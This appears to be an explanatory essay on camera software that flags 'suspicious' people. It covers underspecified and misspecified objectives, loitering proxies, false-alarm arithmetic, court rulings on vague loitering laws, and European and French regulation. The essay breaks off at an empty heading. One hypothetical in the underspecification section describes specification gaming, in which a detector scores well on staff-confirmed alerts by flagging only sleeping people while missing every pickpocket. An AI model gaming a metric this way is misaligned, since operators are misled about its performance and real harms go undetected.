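# Suspicious Behavior Detection as an Underspecified Objective for AI Systems

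## What a detector of suspicious behavior does and why its objective is incomplete

Suspicious behavior detection means watching people for conduct that suggests they have done something harmful or are about to. Guards, police officers and shop detectives have long done this by eye. In recent years, police forces and transport operators have given part of this work to software, which analyzes live camera footage and alerts a person when something looks wrong. The German city of Mannheim has used such a system since 2018, and Hamburg has tested the same one. In Berlin, 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a roundabout around an underground station, began continuous automated analysis on 28 October 2026 (Schwarzbeck, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, 2026). New York's transit agency wants cameras on the front of subway trains to spot people on the tracks, and the same cameras could track "erratic movement"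 at platform edges (Khalifeh, *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people*, 2026).

A system's objective is what its designers intend it to achieve. "Find suspicious people" is an underspecified objective because it leaves so many cases open that the designers of systems that behave quite differently could all claim to have met it.

The operator of a hypothetical city railway station has bought software that monitors its cameras and has given it one instruction, to report suspicious people. At five in the afternoon, a traveler has been standing by the ticket machines for 25 minutes, looking up at every arrival, because her friend's train is late. A rough sleeper lies on cardboard just inside the entrance. A street vendor has spent an hour approaching strangers in the ticket hall to sell umbrellas while watching for staff. A lost tourist paces the platform, doubles back, photographs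 the signs and lets three trains leave. A pickpocket enters, moves and leaves with the crowd, never standing still, and on video he looks like a commuter.

### From video to consequence

In the first stage, cameras turn the hall into a flat picture, and whatever they miss is lost to every later stage. Transport for London (TfL) tested a detector at Willesden Green, an Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023, using analogue cameras about 20 years old. *Smart Stations*, TfL's closing review of the trial, reports that direct sunlight spoiled detections. It also reports that the images were so limited that engineers had to mark out "regions of interest", outside which the software was unlikely to detect anything.

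Next, tracking software finds each person in each frame and links their detections into one path with one identity number. The waiting traveler appears as a point that hardly moves. If a pillar hides her for a moment and the software gives her a new number, the count of her 25 minutes restarts from zero.

The scoring stage turns the path, or the images themselves, into a number for how closely they match what the operator is looking for. The system flags any person, vehicle or clip that scores above a threshold, and a flag sent to a human is called an alert. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which a sensitive threshold catches nearly everything but produces many false alarms, while a strict one produces fewer but misses more.

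At a hearing of Berlin's state parliament in June 2026, Markus Müller, a researcher from the Fraunhofer institutes that developed the Mannheim system, described an alert as a pop-up window, perhaps with a chime. A trained officer then either sends a patrol or clicks the alert away. Müller insisted that the software itself makes no decisions (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026, verbatim record).

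The human response to an alert is what matters to the person on camera, and it varies a great deal. Kottbusser Tor is a weapons-ban zone where police may check anyone without a specific reason. In *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (2026), a guide from a news site critical of surveillance, Schwarzbeck points out that an officer at the screen can therefore order a search without seeing any offense. At Willesden Green, the alerts went to station supervisors, who had no such powers. They received about 55 alerts a day and acknowledged over 60 percent of them, some of them hours or even days late.

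### How the software scores people

Designers have three main ways to build the scoring stage, and the oldest is to write the rules by hand. TfL set an alert for anyone who loitered in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes or sat on a bench for more than ten. Berlin's police wrote a similar rule for a planned system around government buildings, which became public after hackers leaked the city's files. *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen* (Kurz, 2026) reports that the software must detect any abandoned object larger than 30 centimeters that lies there for more than 30 seconds. Anyone can read, check and dispute such a rule, but it misses whatever its author did not anticipate. For example, a rule about standing still will not detect a pickpocket who keeps moving.

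Other designers collect clips, have people label them, and train a model until its scores agree with the labels. Mannheim's software distinguishes 15 categories of behavior. These include hitting, kicking, shoving and strangling, which police want to find, as well as dancing, hugging and cycling, which were added so that the model can tell harmless scenes from violent ones. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* notes that the system can still confuse hugging with strangling. In a variant that uses no examples of harm, designers train a model only on ordinary footage, to reconstruct it or to predict what comes next. They treat a large error as an anomaly, an observation that is rare or poorly predicted relative to the data taken as normal.

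With a vision-language model, the designer can write the objective as a sentence. Such a model is trained on very large collections of images and text, and it answers written requests about pictures in writing. The station operator sends it a few frames at a time with a sentence such as "Report anyone behaving suspiciously" and gets back a yes or no, a rating or a short description. Nobody has to film actors or choose a number of minutes, and the operator can change the objective by editing the sentence. But nobody at the station has chosen what "suspicious" means. That depends on how other people used the word in the training data, which the operator has probably never seen.

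### Why "suspicious" is unlike "red" or "running"

Software can establish from a few seconds of video that someone is running, and people who disagree can replay the clip. Replaying it can't settle whether the person is suspicious, because "suspicious" describes what an observer infers about someone's intentions, and a person running for a bus can look the same on video as a person running away. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told Berlin's state parliament that there is no sensor for aggression or criminal intent.

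The inference also depends on the setting. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues give the example of punching, which signals violence unless it happens in a boxing gym. Similarly, the traveler who waits for 25 minutes is unremarkable at five in the afternoon, but a guard would probably walk over at three in the morning, when no trains are due.

Calling someone suspicious implies that somebody should do something about it. A person lying on the floor might need a doctor, a blanket, a police check or to be left alone. At Willesden Green, the alert for a person on the floor picked up rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances, and TfL presented this as a chance to offer them care. On Hamburg's Hansaplatz, a person who lies down comes to the attention of the police. The posture is the same in both places, but the operators had different responses in mind when they chose what to detect.

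Researchers who study loitering face all of these problems. *Identifying Loitering Behavior with Trajectory Analysis* (Núñez, Li and colleagues) defines loitering as remaining in an area "without obvious purpose" and notes that earlier definitions differ widely. This definition depends on the observer, since the traveler's purpose is obvious to her friend but may not be to a stranger. Loitering laws raise the same difficulty.

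Different observers would flag different people among the five in the station. A theft officer would notice the pickpocket repeatedly looking at open bags and wonder whether the vendor is distracting people for a partner. The station manager would flag anyone trading or sleeping on the premises, because the bylaws prohibit both. A suicide-prevention worker would first flag the tourist, who is pacing near the platform edge and letting trains go by. The last column shows who would be flagged under a 15-minute limit in the ticket hall.

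| | Theft officer | Station manager | Suicide-prevention worker | 15-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting traveler | – | – | – | flag |
| Rough sleeper | – | flag | – | flag |
| Street vendor | flag | flag | – | flag |
| Lost tourist | – | – | flag | – |
| Pickpocket | flag | – | – | – |

All three staff members acted reasonably and followed the instruction to report suspicious people. Pooling their opinions does not help much, because nobody in the station gets a flag from all three, and a detector that flagged anyone with a flag in any column would flag all five people.

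### Underspecified and misspecified objectives

Designers have to turn an objective into a specification that software can use, such as a written rule, labeled data, a score or a prompt. Specifications usually rely on a proxy, a measurable sign used in place of something that can't be measured directly. Transport for London (TfL) originally wanted to detect acts of aggression but lacked the training data, so it detected raised arms instead, which it considered common in aggressive behavior. The trigger produced 66 alerts during a trial in which staff reported no workplace violence. However, the count includes staged tests, and TfL also meant the gesture as a way for threatened staff to call for help, so the gap between alerts and reported violence is weaker evidence against the proxy than it would otherwise be.

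An objective is misspecified when its specification gives a definite but wrong answer. At Willesden Green, the software was meant to catch fare evaders by detecting two people passing through a ticket gate together. It detected them reliably, but many were parents with children, and the alerts peaked at school travel times. TfL corrected this by excluding tailgating alerts for anyone shorter than the gate. Its dashboard also had a button for errors of this kind, "Valid (No Action Required)", which supervisors pressed when the software had detected what the requirements described but no action was needed.

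The repair was possible because everyone already agreed about the parents. An underspecified objective is harder to repair because there is no agreed answer to compare the output with. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reported that the Berlin police tender for the government buildings, which also produced the 30-centimeter rule, called for detecting "loitering or walking around for no reason". An engineer could meet that requirement with a time limit of either five minutes or fifty minutes.

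Setting a time limit makes the software predictable, but it doesn't ensure that the software detects what the operator cares about. A 15-minute limit flags the waiting traveler, and if the operator was worried about theft, the limit has turned an underspecified objective into a misspecified one. A limit also reflects the purpose it was chosen for. TfL based some of its time limits on past suicide attempts on its network, so the alert for a person who sits too long on a bench is meant to protect that person. An operator who copied the ten-minute limit into a crime detector would have no evidence to support it.

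Müller's answer to such worries is that a human reviews what the system flags. He compared the system to a colleague on patrol who taps you on the shoulder and asks whether something over there is interesting. This answer has some merit, since human guards have always worked from vague instructions and mostly cope. But a supervisor sees only the flags that arrive, so she can dismiss the alert about the traveler but can't correct the system's failure to flag the pickpocket. Marx also told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that people asked to check a machine's suggestion tend to believe it.

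Müller also rejected the vague objective for his own system. He doubted that anyone could define "atypical" movement and said that his team trains its network only on kicking, hitting and strangling. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the Hamburg test of this technology, had told the same hearing that the test was an experiment in detecting "so-called atypical movements" and that it produced alarms over embraces, children kicking footballs and people with prams.

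### The other meaning of underspecification

Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecified" for a second problem, which lies in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test examples held out from the same setting as the training data. Experiments on several kinds of data have shown that these models can behave very differently in use.

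Suppose the station operator gives up on "suspicious" and asks only for people who take something out of a stranger's bag, which is a fairly clear instruction. The operator hires actors, films them in an empty ticket hall and labels each clip $x_i$ with $y_i = 1$ for a theft or $y_i = 0$ for none. One model, $f$, learns to rely on a hand entering a bag. Another, $g$, relies on two people standing very close together, which in these clips happened only during thefts. Both label every held-out clip correctly. On the platform at rush hour, $g$ flags the whole crowd, so $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for nearly everyone. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its measure of underspecification on the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions on data of another kind.

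Clips from a crowded platform would distinguish $f$ from $g$, but more clips of actors in an empty hall would not. The operator cannot learn from any amount of footage whether the rough sleeper should be reported. A detector of "suspicious" behavior usually has both problems, and a good test score is not evidence that its makers have dealt with either.

Both differ from specification gaming, which means scoring well on a specification without achieving its intended goal. For example, a detector graded on the share of its alerts that staff confirm could score almost perfectly by flagging only people asleep on the floor, even if it missed every pickpocket.

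### Counting mistakes

Arguments about whether a detector works depend on three quantities that are easy to confuse. The base rate is the share of all observed people or events that are what the operator is looking for. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people or events that the detector flags. The hit rate is the share of flagged people or events that are what the operator is looking for.

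The Berlin tender allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25 percent, heise online reported, but the accuracy this requires depends heavily on how the rate is defined. Marx took such a figure to mean that three alerts in four should be real, a hit rate of 75 percent. He applied it to Alexanderplatz, a busy square with at least 100,000 harmless scenes a day and perhaps 100 real incidents, a base rate of about 0.1 percent. To meet the target, a detector that catches all 100 incidents can produce only 33 false alerts, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.03 percent. Marx said that current research falls far short of this on real footage. If the police instead meant a false positive rate of 25 percent, the same square would produce 25,000 false alerts a day, and the hit rate would be 0.4 percent.

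Hamburg's three-month test gives some idea of real performance, although the police who collected the figures do not consider them very reliable. Marx counts 1,400 alerts, of which eleven were relevant to the police, a hit rate of 0.8 percent. Knopp's account to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin also gives the number of suspected crimes, which was one. If only suspected crimes count as hits, the rate for the same test falls below 0.1 percent.

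## Deciding who defines "suspicious" and what the definition says

Hamburg's hit rate depended on whether a hit meant anything relevant to the police or only a suspected crime. Many people, from parliament to the control room, are in a position to decide what counts.

### Who is in a position to decide

Annotators, who label training clips, make some of the least visible decisions. When a clip shows a man with his arm around another man's neck, an annotator decides whether the software will learn it as strangling or as a hug. Individual users also decide, as the supervisors at Willesden Green did whenever they marked a valid alert as needing no action. A user who types a request into a vision-language model writes the whole definition.

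Site owners define suspicion by what they want to protect. French shops, for example, have installed software that analyzes customers' movements for signs of theft. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a French digital-rights group's review of a new security law, reports that shops are still installing it even though France's highest administrative court and its data-protection regulator have both declared it illegal. The software's supporters in parliament want to change the law to allow it. A report on their bill for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, notes that shops particularly exposed to assault or theft are already allowed to use ordinary cameras.

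Police forces write the requirements for the systems they buy, as Berlin's did for the government buildings. They also influence the law. When Chicago drafted an ordinance against loitering by gangs in 1992, the police department successfully lobbied the city council to keep the wording broad, according to Farrar's law-journal article *Just Hangin' Around*. Vendors then turn all these demands into categories and default settings.

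Legislatures and courts can overrule anyone else's definition of "suspicious", but courts usually consider a definition only after it has harmed someone. In France, the legislature has to act first. For example, according to *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024), guidance from the data-protection regulator CNIL, a town may not add software to its street cameras to detect illegally dumped rubbish unless a law authorizes it.

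### Specific facts instead of a definition

American judges have dealt with vague definitions of suspicion for decades, because police officers need a reason to stop people. The leading case began in Cleveland in October 1963, when Martin McFadden, a veteran detective, noticed two men who "didn't look right to me at the time", he later testified. He could not say what had first caught his eye. He watched them for about ten minutes as they took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in and returning to confer, about a dozen times. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, so he approached them, patted down the coat of one of the men, John Terry, and found a pistol.

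In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search 8–1. Courts have since read the decision as allowing a brief stop on "reasonable suspicion", which requires less evidence than an arrest does. The officer must point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. McFadden met this standard because he could cite the dozen trips past the window. His first impression alone would have been a hunch, which is not enough to justify a stop.

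The justices did not list suspicious acts and could hardly have done so, since Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that each of the men's acts might have been innocent in itself and that two men standing on a corner are nothing unusual. Instead, he set up a procedure in which an officer names the facts and a judge later decides whether they were sufficient. "Suspicious" remains underspecified, but officers have to defend their reading of it, and later officers can learn from the rulings.

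Judges mostly see stops in which the police found something, since a person they stop, search and release rarely has a case to bring. This weakness in the procedure matters for software too. Naming facts can also become a formality, as it could for New York officers who justified stops by ticking boxes such as "furtive movements".

### Why the Court struck down loitering laws

Some cities went further than stopping people and made suspicious conduct itself a crime. Jacksonville, Florida, had an ordinance against many kinds of people, including "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people who wandered about without a lawful purpose. Police used it to arrest two white women and two Black men for "prowling by auto" as they drove from a restaurant to a nightclub. The officers said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that had been broken into several times, but there was no sign of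 a break-in that night.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). The Court objected that an ordinary person could not tell from the text what it prohibited, that it criminalized normally innocent activities, and that it encouraged arbitrary arrests by giving the police "almost unfettered discretion".

Chicago's 1992 ordinance was narrower. An officer who reasonably believed that at least one person in a group was a gang member, and who saw the group loitering, had to order everyone to leave. Anyone who disobeyed committed a crime, whether or not they belonged to a gang. The city defined loitering as "to remain in any one place with no apparent purpose". In three years, police issued more than 89,000 dispersal orders and made more than 42,000 arrests.

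In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck this law down as well, by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens called the standard "inherently subjective" because it depended on whether a purpose was apparent to the officer on the scene. He gave the example of a gang member and his father standing outside Wrigley Field, a Chicago baseball stadium. The ordinance treated them the same whether they were there to rob a fan or to see a star player.

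Stevens also found that the wording missed much of what worried the city council. Gangs that stand on a corner to show that they control it have a very apparent purpose, and so do drug dealers. Read literally, the definition covered the father at the stadium but not the intimidation that had led the council to act, so the ordinance was misspecified as well as underspecified.

Chicago's police had tried to limit the ordinance's harm with an internal order that allowed only certain officers to enforce it, and only in selected areas, which the department did not publish. The order did not persuade the Court, because a person arrested outside those areas could not have used it as a defense.

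Chicago could have defined the offense better. In a separate opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested that the city could directly ban gatherings meant to intimidate residents, or read "apparent purpose" more narrowly. In 2000, Chicago passed a new ordinance that covers gang members who stay in a place to control territory, intimidate others or conceal crimes. Officers still have to judge people's purposes, but the council has chosen which ones matter.

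### How far this reasoning applies to software

These decisions do not directly limit what a camera system may look for. The Court's rule against vague laws protects people from being punished under those laws, and an alert from a detector is not a punishment. The constitutional question arises when an officer acts on the alert.

The Court's concern about discretion applies differently to different detectors. A 15-minute limit treats everyone in the ticket hall alike as long as the tracking works, which no one could say of Chicago's officers. But someone in an office still used discretion to choose 15 minutes, and that one choice applies to every future passenger. A vision-language model instructed to report suspicious people is much closer to the Chicago ordinance, except that a person's purpose now has to be apparent to a model instead of an officer.

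Fair notice is harder to apply to detectors. A criminal law should be public so that people can avoid the forbidden conduct, and if they all avoid it, the law has succeeded. But a detector usually relies on a proxy, which people can avoid while still doing the harm. If the operator publishes the 15-minute limit, the waiting traveler can take a walk after 14 minutes, but a thief who would otherwise have waited by the machines can do the same and still steal. Operators therefore have a reason for secrecy that legislators lack. That secrecy leaves harmless people unable to find out why guards keep approaching them.

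The demand for specific facts applies most directly to detection software. An officer can testify that "she stood by the ticket machines for 25 minutes," and a judge can check that against the recording, although it may not justify a stop. If the officer says only that "the software gave her a score of 0.87," the judge doesn't learn what she did. The score resembles the anonymous tip in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), in which a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. He was, but the Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the police had no basis for trusting the caller before they searched him.

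One advantage of a detector over an anonymous caller is that its owner can measure how often it is right. That measurement may not help the police, because a judge who knew how few of Hamburg's alerts were relevant would have little reason to accept one as grounds for a stop unless the officer had also seen something suspicious.

### France's list of eight events

French legislators tried to avoid the word "suspicious". Their law of 19 May 2023, passed ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed a trial of software that analyzes camera images at large sporting and cultural events and on nearby public transport. The software could look only for "predetermined events" that might indicate terrorism or a serious threat to people's safety, and it could not use facial recognition. The government named the events in a decree of 28 August 2023. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, it also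 had to publish an assessment of the risks and of the benefit it expected from detecting them.

The list has eight events. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025) is an independent committee's evaluation of the trial, in which the Paris police and the transport operators SNCF and RATP took part. The middle column below gives examples of what someone still has to decide before software can detect each event.

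| Event in the decree | Still to be decided | Result of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned object | How large, and how long unattended | Poor, with many irrelevant alerts |
| Weapon carried or used | How much of it must be visible | No convincing result |
| Person or vehicle moving against the flow | Which direction is normal | Good |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area | Where the boundary runs | Good |
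| Person on the ground after a fall | How to tell a fall from lying down | No convincing result |
| Crowd movement | How fast, and how many people | Weak |
| Too many people in one place | How many per square meter | Mixed |
| Fire | How much flame or smoke | No convincing result |

The software did best on forbidden areas and wrong-way movement, which an operator can define with little ambiguity by drawing a line or an arrow on the image. Results also varied with the operator, lighting and camera position. A clear definition did not guarantee success, since the trial gave no good reason to rely on the software to detect fires, even though everyone agrees on what a fire is. The committee could judge whether software detected the events, but this did not show that the events are useful signs of terrorism. An abandoned bag, for example, is only a proxy, and nearly all abandoned bags belong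 to people who forgot them.

The list also excludes most of what the five people in the station were doing. The waiting traveler, the vendor and the pickpocket match none of the events. Neither does the rough sleeper, who lay down without falling, although software could easily mistake this for a fall. The tourist would match only if she strayed into a forbidden area. The system would be useless to a theft officer, as the legislators intended, because they had authorized it only against terrorism and serious threats to safety.

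The trial first ended in March 2025. Parliament then revived it until the end of 2027 in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics. One supporter had told colleagues at the Assemblée nationale that the first trial had left too little time, and that an experiment should not go on forever. A few months later, the government asked for three more years and assured deputies that the purposes would stay strictly the same. Green deputies wanted to keep the 2027 date and wrote in an amendment that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective.

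The government won, and the text in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026) extends the trial to 31 December 2030 and keeps the restriction to predetermined events. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld most of the wider security law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The trial is therefore running again in late 2026, and police can now also use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The interior minister chooses those places.

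La Quadrature du Net considers this nearly unlimited. Authorizations at such places can last three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. Officials have found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts. The French experience suggests that defining what software may detect does little to limit where and for how long it is used, so those limits need to be defined separately.

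### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not ban the detection of suspicious behavior as such. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned using AI to predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, whether they will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people, and bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Software that reports a man pacing on a platform can comply with these bans because it relies on what he is doing and does not identify him.

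Suppliers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk have stricter duties. They must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. One high-risk category is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the way a person moves. A company that sells a detector of "hostile intent" could easily fall into this category. If it sold the same software as a detector of "rapid arm movements", it could argue that it was not inferring anyone's intentions. The rule gives suppliers a reason to describe their systems by what they measure, which is clearer for buyers but may hide what the measurement is for.

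These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Even under the original timetable, systems already on the market had to comply only if their design changed significantly, and those intended for public authorities had until August 2030. So of these two sets of rules, only the bans apply today to most detectors that were already running before August 2026.

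### A vendor's menu

In the United States, a private company, Flock Safety, has written one of the most widely used lists of reasons for surveillance. It runs a network of more than 120,000 cameras, most of them license-plate readers. Chatellier (2026) recounts in *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* that three students founded the company in 2017, after police told one of them they could do nothing about car break-ins near his home without the burglars' plate numbers. Chatellier attributes much of Flock's success to its connected cameras, which let a police department search far beyond its own town. Flock also sells alerts about patterns of vehicle movement.

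An officer who searches Flock's cameras selects a type of offense from a menu that includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations" along with burglary and hit-and-run. For *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, an investigation in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) obtained the search records of the police in Plano, a small town in Illinois. Police departments had selected the curfew, loitering and vagrancy category for more than 1,200 searches that included Plano's cameras. Most of the departments were in Illinois or neighboring states, but one was in Norcross, Georgia, more than 600 miles away. Its search on 31 January covered 6,098 camera networks.

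The category combines curfew violations, loitering and vagrancy, which are very different offenses. A curfew violation can be defined fairly exactly, for example as being under 17 and outdoors after 11 p.m. The Supreme Court struck down Chicago's loitering law and Jacksonville's vagrancy law because their definitions were vague. Many places still have loitering laws narrow enough to be valid, so an officer may have a lawful reason for such a search. But the records do not separate the three offenses, so a supervisor who reviews them cannot tell whether the officer was looking for a missing teenager or for someone who had been standing around.

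A search that covers 6,098 networks can appear in the records of every one of them, so the figure of 1,200 in Plano's records mostly reflects how far other departments' searches reach. It is not a count of loitering cases in Plano, and adding up the records of several towns would count many searches more than once. The records also cannot show what officers would have done without this category. Some might have dropped the search, while others would have picked a different reason.

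A menu of search reasons influences what officers do. By including loitering, Flock has made it an ordinary reason to search thousands of networks, and an officer can select it without naming any specific fact. Having officers write their own reasons does not solve this. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, found that officers had entered reasons such as "residency verification" and "employment". One sheriff's office in Missouri ran six searches for "employment" across 2,853 networks. Neither a menu nor a text field restrains officers unless someone reads the entries and can refuse the search. A vendor could split the category into three, remove loitering, or limit searches for minor offenses to an officer's own town. Any of these changes would affect thousands of departments without any city council voting on it.

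### Objectives as incomplete contracts

No list or law settles every case, and neither does a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not state what the parties should do in every possible situation. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, writing down each case is expensive, and courts cannot verify some things that matter. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that designers fail to write complete objectives for AI systems for much the same reasons.

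"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer would object, that other people would think badly of her and that a court might make her pay. Customs, reputation and law fill in what her contract leaves out, but the robot has none of them unless its designers find a way to build them in.

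If an instruction leaves $n$ cases open, and a detector can flag or ignore each one, then $2^n$ different detectors comply with it. Settling a case halves that number. "Report suspicious people" leaves all five cases in the station open, so $2^5 = 32$ different detectors comply with it.

A new guard at the station starts with the same instruction but settles most of the cases within a week. Colleagues tell her that the rough sleeper is there every night and that the manager wants to hear about vendors. She asks the tourist whether he needs help and learns that he is lost. If she harasses travelers, they complain, and she may lose her job. The detector gets none of this unless somebody turns it into a rule or a label. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing before vision-language models, which have learned many human customs from their training data and would probably classify a person with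 a suitcase as waiting for a train. But such a model still lacks information about this station's customs, and the risk of being fired doesn't discourage it from flagging harmless travelers.

Unlike the parties to a contract, the people on camera have not agreed to anything. A judge can fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties would have wanted. If a court or an engineer filled gaps in the definition of "suspicious" by asking only what the operator and the vendor wanted, the traveler's interest in being left alone would not count. This is one reason to let legislatures decide at least some of the definition, since travelers can vote for legislators.

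### Whether to leave room for discretion

The argument for an open definition is that nobody can list every threat in advance. A list of suspicious acts written in Cleveland in 1963 would probably not have included looking into a shop window a dozen times, and none of the eight French events would have covered it. McFadden noticed it because nobody had told him exactly what to look for. A fixed list also helps people who know what is on it avoid detection. In his dissent in *Morales*, Justice Clarence Thomas added that police need some discretion to keep the peace, and that residents who were afraid of the gangs would suffer if police lost it.

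This is a good argument for giving McFadden discretion, but a much weaker one for software, because he worked under conditions that a detector does not share. He watched a few men for ten minutes, spoke to them before he searched anyone, and later had to explain himself under oath to a defense lawyer. A detector with an open instruction applies it to everyone who passes its cameras, all day, and nobody can cross-examine the model about what it found suspicious. A model's strange idea of what looks wrong also affects people in every station that uses it, whereas an officer's affects the people on his beat.

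An open definition also makes failure hard to prove. The French decree specified abandoned objects, so the committee could report that software was poor at finding them. If the decree had instead specified suspicious situations, each operator could have defended almost any alert, and the committee would have had to decide for itself what the software was supposed to find.

Operators can combine two approaches in the same station. The software can flag a short list of events that staff can verify on the recording, such as a person on the tracks, while guards, who can walk over and ask a question, make the open-ended judgments. The pickpocket may well escape both the software and the guards, as he does in many stations today. An operator who finds that unacceptable should ask for evidence that a detector with a vaguer instruction would catch him.

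## Turning the definition into something a camera or database can measure

Suppose the station operator adds loitering to the short list of events that software should flag. A camera can't record whether someone has a purpose, so the designer needs a proxy, usually the time a person spends in one place. Intel's *Loitering Detection*, a web page for developers building such systems from ready-made parts, treats people "lingering in designated areas" as suspicious but suggests no time limit. Whoever installs the software has to choose the area and the limit.

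### How a loitering alarm works

The tracking software draws a box around every person in every frame. The designer reduces each box to a point, such as the middle of its lower edge, where the feet touch the floor. A step close to the camera covers more of the picture than one at the far end of the hall, so the software converts these points into positions on a floor plan.

The designer draws a zone on the floor plan, and the software counts the frames in which a tracked person is inside it:

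$$D = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[p_t \in Z]$$

Here $p_t$ is the person's position in frame $t$, $Z$ is the zone, and $r$ is the number of frames per second. Each term in the sum equals 1 when the person is in the zone and 0 otherwise, so $D$, the dwell time, is the number of seconds spent there. The software flags the person once $D$ exceeds a limit $L$. At five frames per second, a ten-minute limit is 3,000 frames, and the traveler who waits 25 minutes reaches 7,500.

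The designer must also decide what happens when someone leaves and returns. If the count restarts, the vendor can avoid a flag by stepping outside every nine minutes. If the software adds up visits over the day, a commuter who spends six minutes in the hall each morning and evening exceeds the limit on her way home. Adding up visits would also require the software to recognize her when she returns, which is much more intrusive than timing a single stay.

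### Changing the limit and the zone

Assume that trains leave every five minutes, so the tourist has spent about 15 minutes on the platform, and that the pickpocket needs four minutes between entering the station and leaving it. With a ten-minute limit in the ticket hall, the software flags the traveler, the rough sleeper and the vendor. It misses the tourist and the pickpocket. Other settings flag different people:

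| Zone and limit | Flagged | What the person choosing it has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket hall, 10 minutes | Traveler, rough sleeper, vendor | Nobody needs longer than this to buy a ticket |
| Ticket hall, 30 minutes | Rough sleeper, vendor | Waiting for a late train is normal |
| Ticket hall, 2 hours | Rough sleeper | Staff can ignore an hour of street trading |
| Ticket machines only, 10 minutes | Traveler | The main risk is to people handling money |
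| Platform, 10 minutes | Tourist | Letting trains leave is a warning sign |
| Whole station, 3 minutes | All five | Everyone should pass straight through |

No time limit can flag only the pickpocket, because he spends four minutes in the station, less than any of the other four. Any limit low enough to flag him also flags them, along with many ordinary passengers. A better camera would measure his time more accurately but would not solve this problem.

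### Measuring the shape of a path

Researchers have tried to improve on a time limit by also measuring how people move. In their work on loitering, Núñez and colleagues (2024) review several attempts. Li and colleagues (2015) combined the length of a stay with the angle between a person's starting point and later positions. Guan and Mao (2019) measured how widely a person's walking directions vary, and Nayak and colleagues (2019) set limits for both time and distance. These definitions can disagree even about simple cases. For example, the rough sleeper has stayed in one place for hours but has no walking direction to measure.

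Núñez and colleagues propose defining loitering by four patterns: sitting or standing still in one area for a long time, wandering aimlessly within a small area, and departing from the usual route across the scene, for example by circling an object. They applied the definition to footage from a thermal camera at a port and labeled 19,737 paths. Almost 20 percent counted as loitering, a high share for behavior that is supposed to be unusual. Each clip lasts only two minutes, so the labelers could not tell whether a person who stood still throughout had been there for two minutes or two hours.

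The team then tested whether simple geometry could reproduce the labels. One rule measured the area of the smallest rectangle that fit around a person's path, and another measured the area inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around it. Both rules counted a small area as loitering. About 16 percent of the paths each rule flagged were labeled loitering, compared with about 20 percent of all paths in the data, so flagging paths at random would have done better. A rule that looked for closed loops did much better. Of the paths it flagged, 48 percent were labeled loitering, and it found 40 percent of all the labeled loitering.

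The best method was a random forest, which learns many decision trees from labeled examples and combines their predictions. Of the paths it flagged, 66 percent were labeled as loitering, and it found 47 percent of all the labeled loitering. Among the 3,948 paths in the test, that means about 550 flags, 185 of them wrong, and about 410 missed cases.

Núñez and colleagues offered these results as a baseline, and larger models would probably match the labels better. But even a model that matched every label would only reproduce the judgments of the labelers, who had to guess at people's purposes just as a guard does. The team acknowledges that someone who keeps changing direction in a small space may be searching for something or waiting, and suggests marking cash machines and shops on the map as evidence of what people are doing. In the station, marking the ticket machines would explain why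 someone stood beside them for three minutes, but not why the traveler stood there for 25.

### Scoring unusual motion

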